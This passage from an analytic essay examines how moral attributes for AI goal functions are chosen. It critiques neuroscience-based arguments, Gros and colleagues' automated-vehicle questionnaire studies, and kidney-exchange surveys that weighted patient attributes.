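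The categories are also much broader than the attributes a vehicle needs. A designer who knows that care and fairness have different patterns of brain activity still doesn't know whether physical and psychological harm should be separate attributes. The software learned to recognise categories that the researchers had supplied, so it could not have identified a new one.

### Guessing the process from the activity

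Greene and colleagues inferred that emotion was at work from activity in areas that other researchers had linked to emotion. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference and shows its weakness with Bayes' theorem:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

The left side is the probability that people are using some mental process, given activity in a brain area. It is high only if the area is seldom active without that process. Poldrack estimated this probability for Broca's area, which is known for its role in language. In a large database of experiments, the area was active a little more than twice as often in language tasks as in other tasks. So someone who was 50% confident that a task involved language should become only about 69% confident after seeing activity there.

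The brain areas active in moral studies are no more specific. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust priming via altered fronto-temporal functional connectivity*, moral choices produced more activity than non-moral ones in the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the angular gyrus. People also use these areas to remember events and to imagine other people's thoughts. The visual cortex was more active too, so greater activity in an area during moral choices does not show that the area specializes in morality.

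Stimulation and lesion studies avoid part of this problem because they measure a change in judgement. They still rely on other research to identify which process the stimulated or damaged area supports.

The results also depend on which stories are used. Greene and colleagues had reported that people took longer to approve of personal violations than to reject them, as if they first had to overcome an emotion. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the violation, and that it disappeared when these were removed. In *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*, Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2012) added dilemmas in which following a rule is the less intuitive choice, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. Most of the differences in brain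 activity then depended on whether a judgement was intuitive, not on whether it was utilitarian. A designer's list of attributes based on the original contrast might therefore have reflected how easy or difficult the questions were.

### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

Even a complete understanding of how the brain makes moral judgements would not settle which attributes ought to count. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have still used brain studies to argue against some moral intuitions. Put simply, they argue that the intuition against pushing the man comes from an emotional response to how personal the harm is. Since how personal a harm is has no moral relevance, they say, the intuition deserves little weight.

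Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that the argument depends entirely on its second premise. No brain scan shows that personal contact is morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer have to judge that by the same armchair reflection that other philosophers use. After that, it no longer matters which part of the brain produces the intuition. Berker also doubts that the distinction between personal and impersonal harm matches the cases in which people reject the utilitarian answer.

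Greene (2014) replies in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* that he never meant to derive values from facts alone. A scientific finding can combine with a moral premise that hardly anyone disputes to support a conclusion that people do dispute. For example, if researchers found that juries punish defendants more harshly because of their race, everyone would have a reason to distrust those verdicts, even though the premise that race is irrelevant to punishment does not come from science.

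In a more general argument, he compares the mind to a camera, with emotional intuitions as the automatic settings and deliberate reasoning as the manual mode. The intuitions work well on problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has tuned them for, but are very unlikely to work well on entirely new ones. For unfamiliar problems, he recommends deliberate reasoning, which he thinks favours weighing consequences. Programming a fleet of vehicles is presumably an unfamiliar problem. A critic can reply that deliberate reasoning also starts from intuitions, including the intuition that consequences matter.

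Berker is right that brain evidence cannot rule out an attribute by itself, and Greene is right that the moral premise is not enough either, since someone has to find out which judgements depend on the irrelevant feature. But behavioural experiments can usually establish this. In *Pushing moral buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) used only questionnaires to show that physical force affects people's verdicts. About 31% of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, while about 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch.

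### How much neuroscience is in augmented utilitarianism?

Gros and colleagues say that augmented utilitarianism, the framework behind their list for vehicles, is based on moral psychology and neuroscience. On her university profile, *Dr. C.N. (Chloé) Gros*, Gros includes affective neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces feelings, among the framework's foundations. The claim goes back to Aliman and Kester.

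Aliman and Kester devote one sentence to the neuroscience in their first paper on the framework. They cite Lisa Feldman Barrett and a study by Oosterwijk and colleagues for the view that the brain constructs mental states from past experience and sensations from the body and the world. They infer that moral judgements could vary with a person's biography, culture and physical condition.

The full argument is in a second paper. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, begin with a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems: a system can cope with varied disturbances only if its own responses are varied enough. If people's moral judgements depend on something that a goal function ignores, an attacker can construct a case that the function scores well and most people find appalling. Aliman and Kester then cite Barrett's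 claim that no human decision is free of affect, meaning basic feelings of pleasantness and arousal. They conclude that a function without affective parameters may be too simple to be safe. The three ingredients from Oosterwijk and colleagues enter their formula directly:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

Here x is the experiencer, who again scores a whole transition. The resulting mental state, mₓ, also depends on the experiencer's bodily signals (Bₓ), past experience (Pₓ) and signals from the surroundings (Eₓ). The function vₓ turns this state into a score.

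The parameters from the neuroscience all describe the person judging, whereas moral attributes describe what is being judged. Hunger may make someone judge a driver more harshly, but it is not a reason to condemn the driver. And if affect is part of every moral judgement, its presence cannot show that a list of moral attributes should include fair innings but not social status.

The cited research was not about moral attributes either. Oosterwijk and colleagues scanned people's brains while they generated emotions, bodily feelings and thoughts, and found that all three drew on the same large networks in different proportions. This only indirectly supports Aliman and Kester's statement that the brain has no special moral faculty. Aliman and Kester do not cite the studies by Greene, Schaich Borg or Koenigs and their colleagues. They also reject the idea of a battle between emotion and cognition,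 which is close to how Greene explains the footbridge case. Grounding their work in neuroscience therefore means accepting one side of a dispute among researchers.

In the practical version of Aliman and Kester's formula, members of society agree on a set of measurable parameters, and each person then distributes weights among them. Aliman and Kester do not claim to have derived a list of attributes from brain studies. The division into agent, action and patient comes from dyadic morality, which rests mainly on behavioural experiments.

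In 2025, Gros and colleagues drew their attributes from dyadic morality, biomedical ethics and participants' suggestions. They cite no brain imaging, stimulation or lesion experiments to support any of them. Existing brain findings would favour attributes missing from their list, such as intention and the difference between acting and not acting.

Neuroscience has had more influence on how the researchers want to question people. Gros and colleagues listed lack of immersion as a limitation of their questionnaire, because the framework is supposed to take emotional responses into account, and they proposed virtual reality as the next step. In their follow-up, however, they chose animations over virtual reality so that participants would observe from a detached position, and they warned that too much emotional arousal can bias judgement. Aliman and Kester had blamed bad goal functions on people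 who assign values like remote observers. The two views are compatible, since someone can watch a crash from outside and still be upset by it, but they lead to different experiments.

Aliman and Kester also suggest testing a finished goal function by measuring people's feelings. Participants would experience a simulated event while researchers tracked how pleasant or unpleasant it felt from moment to moment, then added up the results over time and across participants. If the goal function scored an event well but viewers found it very unpleasant, the function might be missing an attribute. Researchers would need to adjust the total for length, since an equally unpleasant film that lasts twice as long would count double. Viewers can also find a justified manoeuvre horrible to watch, and a prejudiced viewer may feel nothing at an unfair one. Researchers would still have to ask viewers what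 had disturbed them.

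## Having people rate a proposed list and add to it

Gros and colleagues derived ten attributes from medical ethics, then tested whether people outside that field thought they should influence a vehicle's decisions. They recruited 100 people on a university campus, paid them €10 each and showed them traffic scenes. After each scene, participants rated how relevant every attribute was and explained their answers. Unlike Moral Machine players, participants could say that an attribute should not count at all, and they could add their own.

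### Ten ratings for each of 22 scenes

The researchers chose eleven instances that together covered the ten attributes. Some described a pedestrian, such as being a child or having a disability, and others concerned the vehicle, such as a delay or damage to the car. For each instance, they wrote a critical scene, with a high probability of harm, and a non-critical scene from ordinary driving. In the critical scene with the cashier and the lawyer, for example, the brakes fail and the vehicle has to choose a path. The non-critical scenes call for smaller decisions, such as how much room to leave someone on a narrow road.

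Participants rated the relevance of ten attributes in each of 22 scenes, from 1 (not at all relevant) to 5 (completely relevant). That made 220 ratings per person, plus written explanations. Participants could also add and rate a new attribute after every scene. At the end, the researchers asked them whether the attributes completely defined the vehicle's decision-making and, if not, what was missing.

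The participants stood in for the experiencers whom a legislature would appoint. They were volunteers aged 18 to 34, so nobody near the end of a normal lifespan rated the relevance of fair innings. Gros and colleagues concede that the sample may be biased, but say they wanted to test their method, not to draw conclusions about particular attributes.

### What participants found relevant

The table shows each attribute's score. Car preservation and social utility correspond to self-preservation and social status in the hierarchy. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if criticality had no effect.

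| Attribute | Critical scenes | Non-critical scenes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 | below 0.001 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 | below 0.001 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 | 0.141 |
| Moral responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 | 0.282 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 | 0.028 |
| Legality | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.001 |
| Lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 | 0.071 |
| Car preservation | 2.01 | 3.80 | below 0.001 |
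| Time of arrival | 1.99 | 2.37 | 0.029 |
| Social utility | 1.86 | 1.63 | 0.219 |

Physical harm ranked first and social utility last in both kinds of scene, but in the Moral Machine, social status had the fifth-largest effect. Gros and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: their students were more progressive, Europeans and North Americans differ, and a forced choice between two outcomes may not reflect what people think. The last explanation fits the Moral Machine's slider data, in which the most common answer on status was to treat people equally.

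Some averages hide strong disagreement. If answers had been spread evenly over the five options, the standard deviation would have been 1.41. It was 1.53 for fair innings in critical scenes and 1.61 for the lottery, so many people must have chosen answers near the ends of the scale. The average of 3.08 for fair innings seems to combine many people who found it very relevant with many who found it hardly relevant at all. People agreed more about physical harm, where the standard deviation was only 0.77.

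The written explanations are one of the study's best features because they point to a possible overlap between attributes that nobody could have discovered from the ratings alone. They suggest that psychological harm scored high mainly because of family status, since the death of someone with a family would distress more people. For vulnerability, the most common explanation was that people with a disability are less able to get out of the way. In a later paper, however, Gros and colleagues define perceived vulnerability as vulnerability that is not directly linked to physical harm, such as that of a disabled person who would suffer the same injuries as anyone else. Participants were apparently thinking about who was more likely to get hit. If they were, a goal function that includes both vulnerability and physical harm would count part of the physical harm twice.

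### One score from several scenes

The later paper compares drawings and animations of the scenes. Its drawings group of 103 people almost certainly consists of the original 100 participants plus three more, although Gros and colleagues do not mention this. Each group includes 73 people aged 18 to 24 and four who did not identify as male or female or preferred not to say. The original sample had 46 women and 50 men, and the drawings group has 47 and 52. Eighteen of the twenty average ratings differ by 0.04 or less, whereas two separate samples of this size would differ by more than 0.1 on a typical attribute more often than not. The other two ratings are for physical harm, which the researchers seem to have averaged differently.

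The drawings group is therefore not a replication, but the later paper is useful because it breaks some ratings down by scene. For each attribute, Gros and colleagues had averaged the ratings for each scene and kept only the highest average among the scenes they considered relevant. They explain that they wanted to know whether an attribute is ever relevant. The maximum is suited to that purpose, but it makes the ranking of attributes unfair, because physical harm could get its score from any of eleven critical scenes and moral responsibility from only one.

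The maximum also hides differences between instances. In the drawings group, vulnerability scored 3.54 in critical scenes, apparently because of the scene with a visually impaired man. It scored 2.59 in the scene with an elderly pedestrian and 2.04 in the one where the pedestrians differed in gender. A designer who saw only the maximum might conclude that people want extra protection for everyone classed as vulnerable in the hierarchy, including women.

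Fair innings shows a similar gap. It scored only 2.42 in the scene with a senior, so its score of 3.11 must come from the scene with a child. Yet unlived years should matter in both scenes if the other pedestrian is an ordinary adult. Gros and colleagues conclude that fair innings is one reason people protect children. That may be right, but the lower score in the senior scene suggests that some participants had a further reason that applies only to children, such as their innocence, and expressed it through the closest attribute on the list. Participants in their twenties may also not think much about how many years a middle-aged person has left.

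It is also unclear what participants took "relevant" to mean. In the critical scene about gender, they gave physical harm an average rating of 4.60. If the vehicle would injure the man and the woman equally badly, physical harm cannot help it decide between them. Participants may have been rating how much harm matters in general, or hoping for a path on which the vehicle hits nobody. Either way, the rating does not measure how much physical harm contributes to the choice.

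Participants rated all ten attributes in every scene, including scenes where an attribute should have been irrelevant. If they gave moral responsibility about 3 points even when no pedestrian had done anything wrong, its score of 3.11 would mean very little. Gros and colleagues report scores only from the scenes they considered relevant, but they have made the data available, so other researchers could check this.

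### Does an emergency change the weights?

Car preservation changed the most between the two kinds of scene. It ranked eighth in critical scenes and second in non-critical ones, only slightly behind physical harm. Legality also became more relevant when little harm was likely, while physical and psychological harm became less relevant. Gros and colleagues count these four differences as significant and infer that the weights in a goal function may have to change with the situation. They propose a separate function for critical situations and compare this to the special rules hospitals adopted for rationing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

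The four differences are probably real, although the researchers used the wrong test. They chose the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for two separate groups of people, but the same people had rated both kinds of scene. A paired test, which looks at how each person's rating changed, would normally detect smaller differences, because people who give high ratings in one kind of scene tend to give high ratings in the other.

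Fair innings shows how much this can matter. Its scores differ by 0.49, with standard deviations of about 1.5 and 1.6. A rough calculation that treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups gives a p-value of 0.03, close to the published one. If each person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.002. The correlation is unknown, but the example shows that the test was more likely to miss a real difference than to indicate a false one.

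Gros and colleagues report four significant differences but do not state their threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.05, fair innings and time of arrival would also count, making six. The researchers may have used a stricter threshold because running ten tests raises the chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, and exactly four p-values are below the resulting 0.005. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction would include all six.

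The contrast between the scenes was also weaker than the researchers intended. According to the later paper, the drawings group classified the critical scenes as critical in 83% of answers, but the non-critical scenes as non-critical in only 60%. Many people evidently saw danger in ordinary driving, so the true effect of criticality may be larger than the table suggests. They may also have understood "critical" differently. According to the original paper, participants could define the word for themselves, but the later paper quotes a question that defines it as a high probability of harm.

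The researchers write that considerations such as fairness and adherence to rules seem more prominent in non-critical scenes, but their table only partly supports this. Legality scored higher in those scenes, while three other attributes that the hierarchy places under fairness (moral responsibility, fair innings and the lottery) scored lower.

The bigger problem is deriving weights from relevance. In a weighted sum, an attribute affects the choice through its weight multiplied by the difference in score between the options. Suppose physical harm has a weight of 0.9 and damage to the car 0.1. If the brakes fail, the options might differ by 0.5 on harm and 0.8 on damage, so harm contributes 0.45 and damage 0.08. If the car is parking in a tight space, the options might differ by 0.01 on harm and 0.3 on damage, so harm contributes 0.009 and damage 0.03. Damage to the car decides only the second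 case, although the weights are the same in both.

People who had these fixed weights in mind could reasonably rate car preservation as almost irrelevant in an emergency and highly relevant in a car park. The ratings therefore fit both fixed weights and weights that change. The difference matters to an engineer because a vehicle with two goal functions needs a rule for when to switch between them, and it may behave erratically near the switching point.

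### What the researchers count as validation

Gros and colleagues evaluated their method by checking whether the attributes received varying scores, whether participants considered the scenes relevant, and whether participants thought the list was complete or could add to it. They concluded that the method passed these checks.

Varying scores show that participants did not give the same answer to everything, which is a useful check on a questionnaire this long, but they do not show that the list is good. Adding irrelevant attributes, such as the colour of the car or the day of the week, would probably produce even more variation. A list of ten attributes that everyone considered completely relevant would fail this test, because every attribute would score 5.

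Gros and colleagues asked participants whether the scene was relevant for identifying the attributes that matter in the population's decision-making about automated driving. They report that 80% of answers were "yes" or "maybe" and 20% were "no". The later paper separates "yes" from "maybe" for the drawings group, with 62% "yes" and 17% "maybe". To answer, participants had to judge the design of a study, and it isn't obvious how a student on campus would be able to do that.

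The test of completeness is even easier to pass, because it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the method. Participants split 51 to 49 on whether the attributes completely defined the vehicle's decision-making. If nearly everyone had said yes, that would have supported the list. Since about half said no, Gros and colleagues instead credit the method with letting people add attributes.

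Low ratings could not count against an attribute either. Participants rated the time of arrival at 1.99 in critical scenes and said that safety should come first. Gros and colleagues keep the attribute anyway, because a car would never move if arrival time were never relevant. The later paper includes this reason in its definition of the attribute. Gros and colleagues are right, but this means that people can give a low rating to an attribute that the vehicle needs. If the researchers decide such cases by argument, the argument rather than the ratings justifies the attribute.

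Gros and colleagues at first claimed only that they had validated a method. But in December 2025 they described the attributes themselves as validated in earlier research, and in her 2026 thesis Gros writes that user studies validated them. The ratings do support some attributes in one sense of "grounded", because students endorsed physical and psychological harm as attributes when asked. They give little such support to social utility, and it is unclear whether participants understood vulnerability as the researchers did.

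A stricter test would include a few irrelevant attributes, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, to find out what scores they get. Researchers could also remove an attribute that almost everyone considers important, such as psychological harm, from the list given to half of the participants. If hardly any of those participants added it, inviting people to add attributes would be a poor way to find gaps.

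### Where the two additions came from

At the end of the questionnaire, people most often suggested considering the vehicle's surroundings and how a crash would affect them. For example, the vehicle might be in a city or on an empty country road. Gros and colleagues added this to the list as environmental harm. They also added energy efficiency, because even an electric vehicle may run on electricity from fossil fuels.

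Turning an answer into an attribute takes some interpretation. Someone who asks whether the vehicle is in a city may be worried about damage to buildings, or about more people getting hurt, which the physical harm attribute already covers. Gros and colleagues do not say how they sorted the answers or how many people proposed each addition. They also did not ask the other participants to rate the two new attributes, so there is less evidence for these than for the attributes already on the list.

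Few people identified a missing attribute. In the drawings group, 51 people said that the attributes did not completely define the vehicle's decisions. According to Gros and colleagues, eight participants proposed relevant new attributes, 16 proposed variations of existing ones, and 14 could not say what was missing. So about one person in thirteen proposed something new, although they could have done so in each of 22 scenes.

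This low number is weak evidence that little was missing, because a ready-made list influences what people think of. Pew Research Center (2025) describes a poll about a US presidential election in which some respondents chose the issue that had mattered most to them from a list of five, while others answered in their own words. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who did not hear it. The comparison is imperfect because each voter named one issue, whereas the students could rate all ten attributes and still add another. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the students might have mentioned more attributes outside the ten if they had not been given a list.

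Many people also skip open-ended questions, and the quality of answers varies widely, according to Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors*. An empty box may mean that someone was satisfied with the list, didn't know what to add, or wanted to finish.

The participants who saw animations provide better evidence for the additions. They were a separate group who worked from the same ten attributes, and they also proposed adding damage to the surroundings and sustainability. This agreement makes it unlikely that the additions reflect the views of only one or two eccentric participants. However, both groups came from universities, and students may be unusually concerned about the climate.

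Different informants notice different gaps in a list. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) draws on interviews with experts about routine driving, including how a vehicle should overtake a cyclist. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rules, but they also weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Gros and colleagues' list includes neither comfort nor public acceptance, even after the additions. Since the list includes arriving on time, which is also a convenience, it would be inconsistent to exclude comfort for not being a moral attribute. Comfort may have been easy to forget because the vehicles in the scenes were empty.

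### Drawings and animations

Participants in the original study saw simple black-and-white drawings with a short text. Gros and colleagues suspected that moving, realistic scenes would make people think harder about who might get hurt and might help them notice further attributes. They kept the text but recreated the scenes as 3D animations, each showing the event from above the vehicle and from behind the pedestrian. They showed these to 101 people, who could watch them as often as they liked and answered the same questions.

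The largest significant differences between the groups were for car preservation in non-critical scenes (3.81 with drawings, 3.11 with animations) and moral responsibility in critical scenes (3.12 with drawings, 3.55 with animations). The researchers also report that physical harm, vulnerability and social status scored higher with animations, at least in some scenes.

The tests for those three attributes exaggerate the evidence. The test statistic, W, comes from comparing each rating in one group with each rating in the other. With one rating per person, groups of 103 and 101 people give 10,403 comparisons, so W cannot be larger than that. For physical harm in non-critical scenes, Gros and colleagues report a W of 547,345. They must have entered each person's ratings of several scenes as if different people had given them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The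 tests for car preservation and moral responsibility do not have this problem.

The animations may not have caused even those two differences. The researchers tested the groups about a year apart and did not assign people to them at random. The groups were similar in age and gender, but 32 people in the animation group had a master's degree, compared with 15 in the drawings group. Any difference between the groups, or anything that changed people's views of automated vehicles between the two tests, could have affected the ratings.

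If the animations did have an effect, the reason is unclear. The researchers see a shift towards utilitarianism, with more attention to harm and less to property. But the average rating for physical harm in critical scenes, where such a shift should be clearest, rose only from 4.54 to 4.63, perhaps because it was already near the top of the scale. The rating for social status also rose. The researchers interpret this as concern for society as a whole, although participants in the original study had overwhelmingly rejected social status as a basis for decisions. Moral responsibility also fits the utilitarian explanation poorly, since a utilitarian has no direct reason to care who caused the danger. Of the twenty average ratings, thirteen were higher in the animation group, six were lower and one was the same, so some of the pattern may simply reflect a group that gave higher ratings.

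Another explanation is that the animations made ordinary driving look dangerous. Viewers correctly classified non-critical scenes only 50% of the time in animations, compared with 60% in drawings, while the figures for critical scenes were almost the same (81% and 83%). People who think a pedestrian is in danger will care less about a scratched bumper. Gros and colleagues discuss this tendency, but they treat it separately from the supposed shift towards utilitarianism.

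In the animation group, physical and psychological harm again scored higher in critical scenes, and car preservation and legality scored higher in non-critical ones. Gros and colleagues did not test these differences for this group, and some were much smaller. The gap for car preservation shrank from 1.80 points to 0.77, as one would expect if viewers saw less contrast between the two kinds of scene.

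The animations did not produce more new attributes. Eight people in each group proposed relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, a larger proportion of the animation group did so, but this is true only among participants who called the list incomplete (8 of 36 in the animation group and 8 of 51 in the other). With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the animation group, 65 of 101 people called the list complete, compared with 52 of 103 in the drawings group. The p-value is 0.045, or about 0.06 with a standard correction for small tables, so the evidence for a difference is marginal. Gros and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the animations helped people understand the vehicle's decisions. But both groups judged the same ten attributes, which did not include environmental harm or energy efficiency. If those two belong on the list, as the researchers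 believe, the 65 people who called it complete overlooked something. The animations may be vivid enough to keep people's attention on the pedestrians in front of the car, which would make them worse than drawings for finding out what the list omits.

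## Asking people to name the attributes themselves

Gros and colleagues' participants could add attributes only after reading ten that the researchers had chosen. Researchers can also ask people what should count before showing them any attributes, so that the researchers' own categories influence the answers less. But someone who doesn't mention an attribute may reject it or may just not have thought of it, whereas someone who gives it a low rating on a supplied list has at least considered it.

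The most thorough attempts to have people name the attributes themselves concern kidney transplants. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant, so hospitals have to decide who comes first, and most people can form an opinion about that without training.

### A hundred people and a blank page

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. Software works out the swaps, and often several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted to use the public's moral views to break such ties.

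They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four patient attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it morally ought not to.

In Freedman's undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), two coders independently sorted the answers into categories. They disagreed mainly because only one coder was using some categories invented partway through, and they settled these differences by discussion. They threw out nonsensical answers, attributes the software already considered (such as medical compatibility), and categories that people mostly wanted to exclude, which left eight categories.

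| Category | What it covers | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | How old the patient is | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural | Exercise, drinking and similar habits | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general | Health apart from the kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | Children or others who rely on the patient | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | Whether the patient has one | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | A long and enjoyable life ahead | 8 | 1 |
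| Societal contribution | What the patient has done for society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | Mental health and readiness for surgery | 6 | 0 |

### From eight categories to three

Freedman and colleagues kept only the first three of the eight categories because the count drops from 44 to 18 after the third. This cut removed 48 of the 225 "ought" answers in the table.

Such a count mostly measures how readily an attribute comes to mind when people have four lines to fill. Freedman and colleagues admit this, and suggest that 30 people might have accepted criminal record if asked about it directly. They also admit that the instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. They chose age because people often named it in informal trials and because existing policy used it to some extent. Their shorter 2018 conference version doesn't mention the example.

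The order changes if we rank attributes by the share of people mentioning them who wanted them to count. All six people who mentioned attitude were in favour, as were eight of the nine who mentioned the patient's expected future. General health had 44 of 53, which would put it fifth. These numbers are too small to justify a different top three, but they show that the cut selected for popularity rather than agreement. The thesis blurs this distinction when it reports that 69% of respondents wanted criminal record included. That figure comes from 9 of the 13 answers that mentioned it, and most of the hundred respondents didn't mention it.

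The most awkward loss is the patient's expected future. Many people who say "age" are probably thinking of the years a patient has left, so the cut may have kept age and dropped the attribute they had in mind. Being young then helps a patient with a poor prognosis as much as one with a good prognosis.

The researchers also narrowed each of the three remaining categories to one example. Age became 30 or 70 years old, behavioural health became one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and general health became skin cancer in remission or no other major problem. People's answers, or the category built from them, had also included diet, exercise and drug use, but none of these reached the next stage.

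### Weights from 8,092 choices

Three attributes with two levels each give eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people saw every pair and chose who should get the kidney. Freedman and colleagues turned these 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a relative of the logit models that economists use. The model treats each choice as a contest between two players:

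P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the score of profile i. The best profile has a score of 1 and the second-best has 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the best over the second-best in about 81% of cases (1/1.236).

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer | Chosen | Score estimated directly | Score built from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | No | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
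| 30 | One a month | In remission | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | Five a day | No | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | One a month | No | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | Five a day | In remission | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | One a month | In remission | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | Five a day | No | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | Five a day | In remission | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column shows scores from a simpler version of the model, in which each drawback multiplies the score by a fixed factor: 0.089 for being 70, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.291 for cancer. The logarithm of the score is therefore a weighted sum of the drawbacks. The published paper seems to print these scores beside the wrong profiles. It gives the young heavy drinker with cancer a score of 0.089, but multiplying the factors for drinking and cancer gives 0.038. Assigning the scores in order of profile number,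 as the table here does, resolves the contradiction.

With that correction, the simple version ranks the profiles exactly as people did and comes close to most of the direct scores. This supports weighted sums, but the test was easy to pass. An attribute with only two levels cannot show a threshold, because a straight line fits any two points. The scores also describe 289 people as a group, so they could hide individuals who decided quite differently.

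### What changed in the matching

The new algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. Then, among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. The scores therefore can't reduce the total number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because nobody in the survey had chosen between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another.

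They ran twenty simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. With or without the scores, about 61.7% of patient-donor pairs found a match. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the change affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

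The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993) in the same order. The matches hardly changed, because a tie-breaker depends on the order of the scores, and the size of the gaps between them seldom matters.

This makes the earlier cut to the list of attributes more important than the precision of the scores. Two patients of the same age, with the same drinking habits and no cancer, are tied even if one of them has three small children. Better scores can't separate them, because the profile doesn't mention children. Freedman and colleagues did not simulate a longer list, so the size of the effect is unknown. They call their study a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. However, they doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much dependents should count.

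### Twenty people explain their reasons

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States online. They asked each person to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviews began with an open question about which features of a patient should count and which should not. The interviewer then went through a list of nine features and asked about any that the participant had not mentioned.

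Almost everyone named age without prompting, so it would probably have ranked high in the earlier survey even without the hint. Almost everyone also volunteered that features such as race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. Most people accepted time on the waiting list as a factor, and many accepted dependents. People were divided over lifestyle, obesity and criminal record, and few wanted to consider how many hours a patient could work after the transplant.

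The interviewers asked people to name attributes themselves before asking about a list of them, so the interviews also show what the open question misses. Three people brought up lifestyle on their own. Another eight said it was relevant when the interviewer asked about past smoking or drinking. That question may have encouraged them to say yes, but others who were asked it disagreed. A researcher who asked only the open question would have missed most of the support for this attribute.

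The interviews were even better at uncovering the reasons behind an answer. People gave three reasons for considering time on the waiting list. Some thought it showed how urgently a patient needed the kidney, some wanted to recognise years of suffering on dialysis, and others thought that whoever had waited longest should go first. Someone who joined the list last month and will die within the year without a transplant has a strong claim for the first reason but a weak one for the other two. People also had different reasons for considering lifestyle. Some used past drinking to predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney, and others held patients responsible for damaging the old one. A patient who has been sober for ten years does well by the first standard but badly by the second. Both views fall under "health, behavioural" in Freedman's categories.

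Keswani and colleagues then showed each participant three pairs of patients. They built the first pair around two features that the participant had called relevant, with one feature favouring each patient. In the other two pairs the patients differed in more ways, and participants used various rules of thumb to cope:

- They ignored features on which the two patients were nearly equal.
- Eight people settled a difficult choice by a single prominent feature, such as the years of life the patient would gain.
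- Four gave each patient points for favourable features, sometimes with extra points for the important ones.

Most participants said that giving each feature a weight best described their method, but they could say only which features counted more, not how much more.

Four of the 20 changed their minds about an attribute while explaining themselves. One had said working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Two changed their views on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six people were unsure, and some said more information might change their judgements. A list that people write at the start of an interview can therefore differ from the one they would write at the end.

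### How a threshold breaks a weighted sum

Ten of the 20 participants applied a threshold or another nonlinear transformation to a feature. Three of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. This threshold probably came from the interviewers, who had told everyone that people survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average.

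Suppose a participant thinks that having dependents is worth five extra years of life, and that the number of dependents is irrelevant. She faces two choices:

| | Patient A | Patient B | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 dependent, gains 10 years | No dependents, gains 13 years | A |
| Second choice | 2 dependents, gains 10 years | 1 dependent, gains 13 years | B |

A simple weighted sum gives d points for each dependent and y points for each year. It reproduces the first choice only if d + 10y is greater than 13y, so d must be greater than 3y. It reproduces the second only if 2d + 10y is less than d + 13y, so d must be less than 3y. No weights can meet both conditions, because the patients in each case differ by one dependent and three years. The sum gives every dependent the same number of points, so it cannot represent a rule in which the first dependent matters and the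 second doesn't.

A designer can fix this with a scoring function that gives 0 for no dependents and 1 for any number. But the designer has to know that the threshold exists and where it lies, which varies. Some participants counted dependents only if they were young, so the value of one attribute depends on another and the function needs an extra term.

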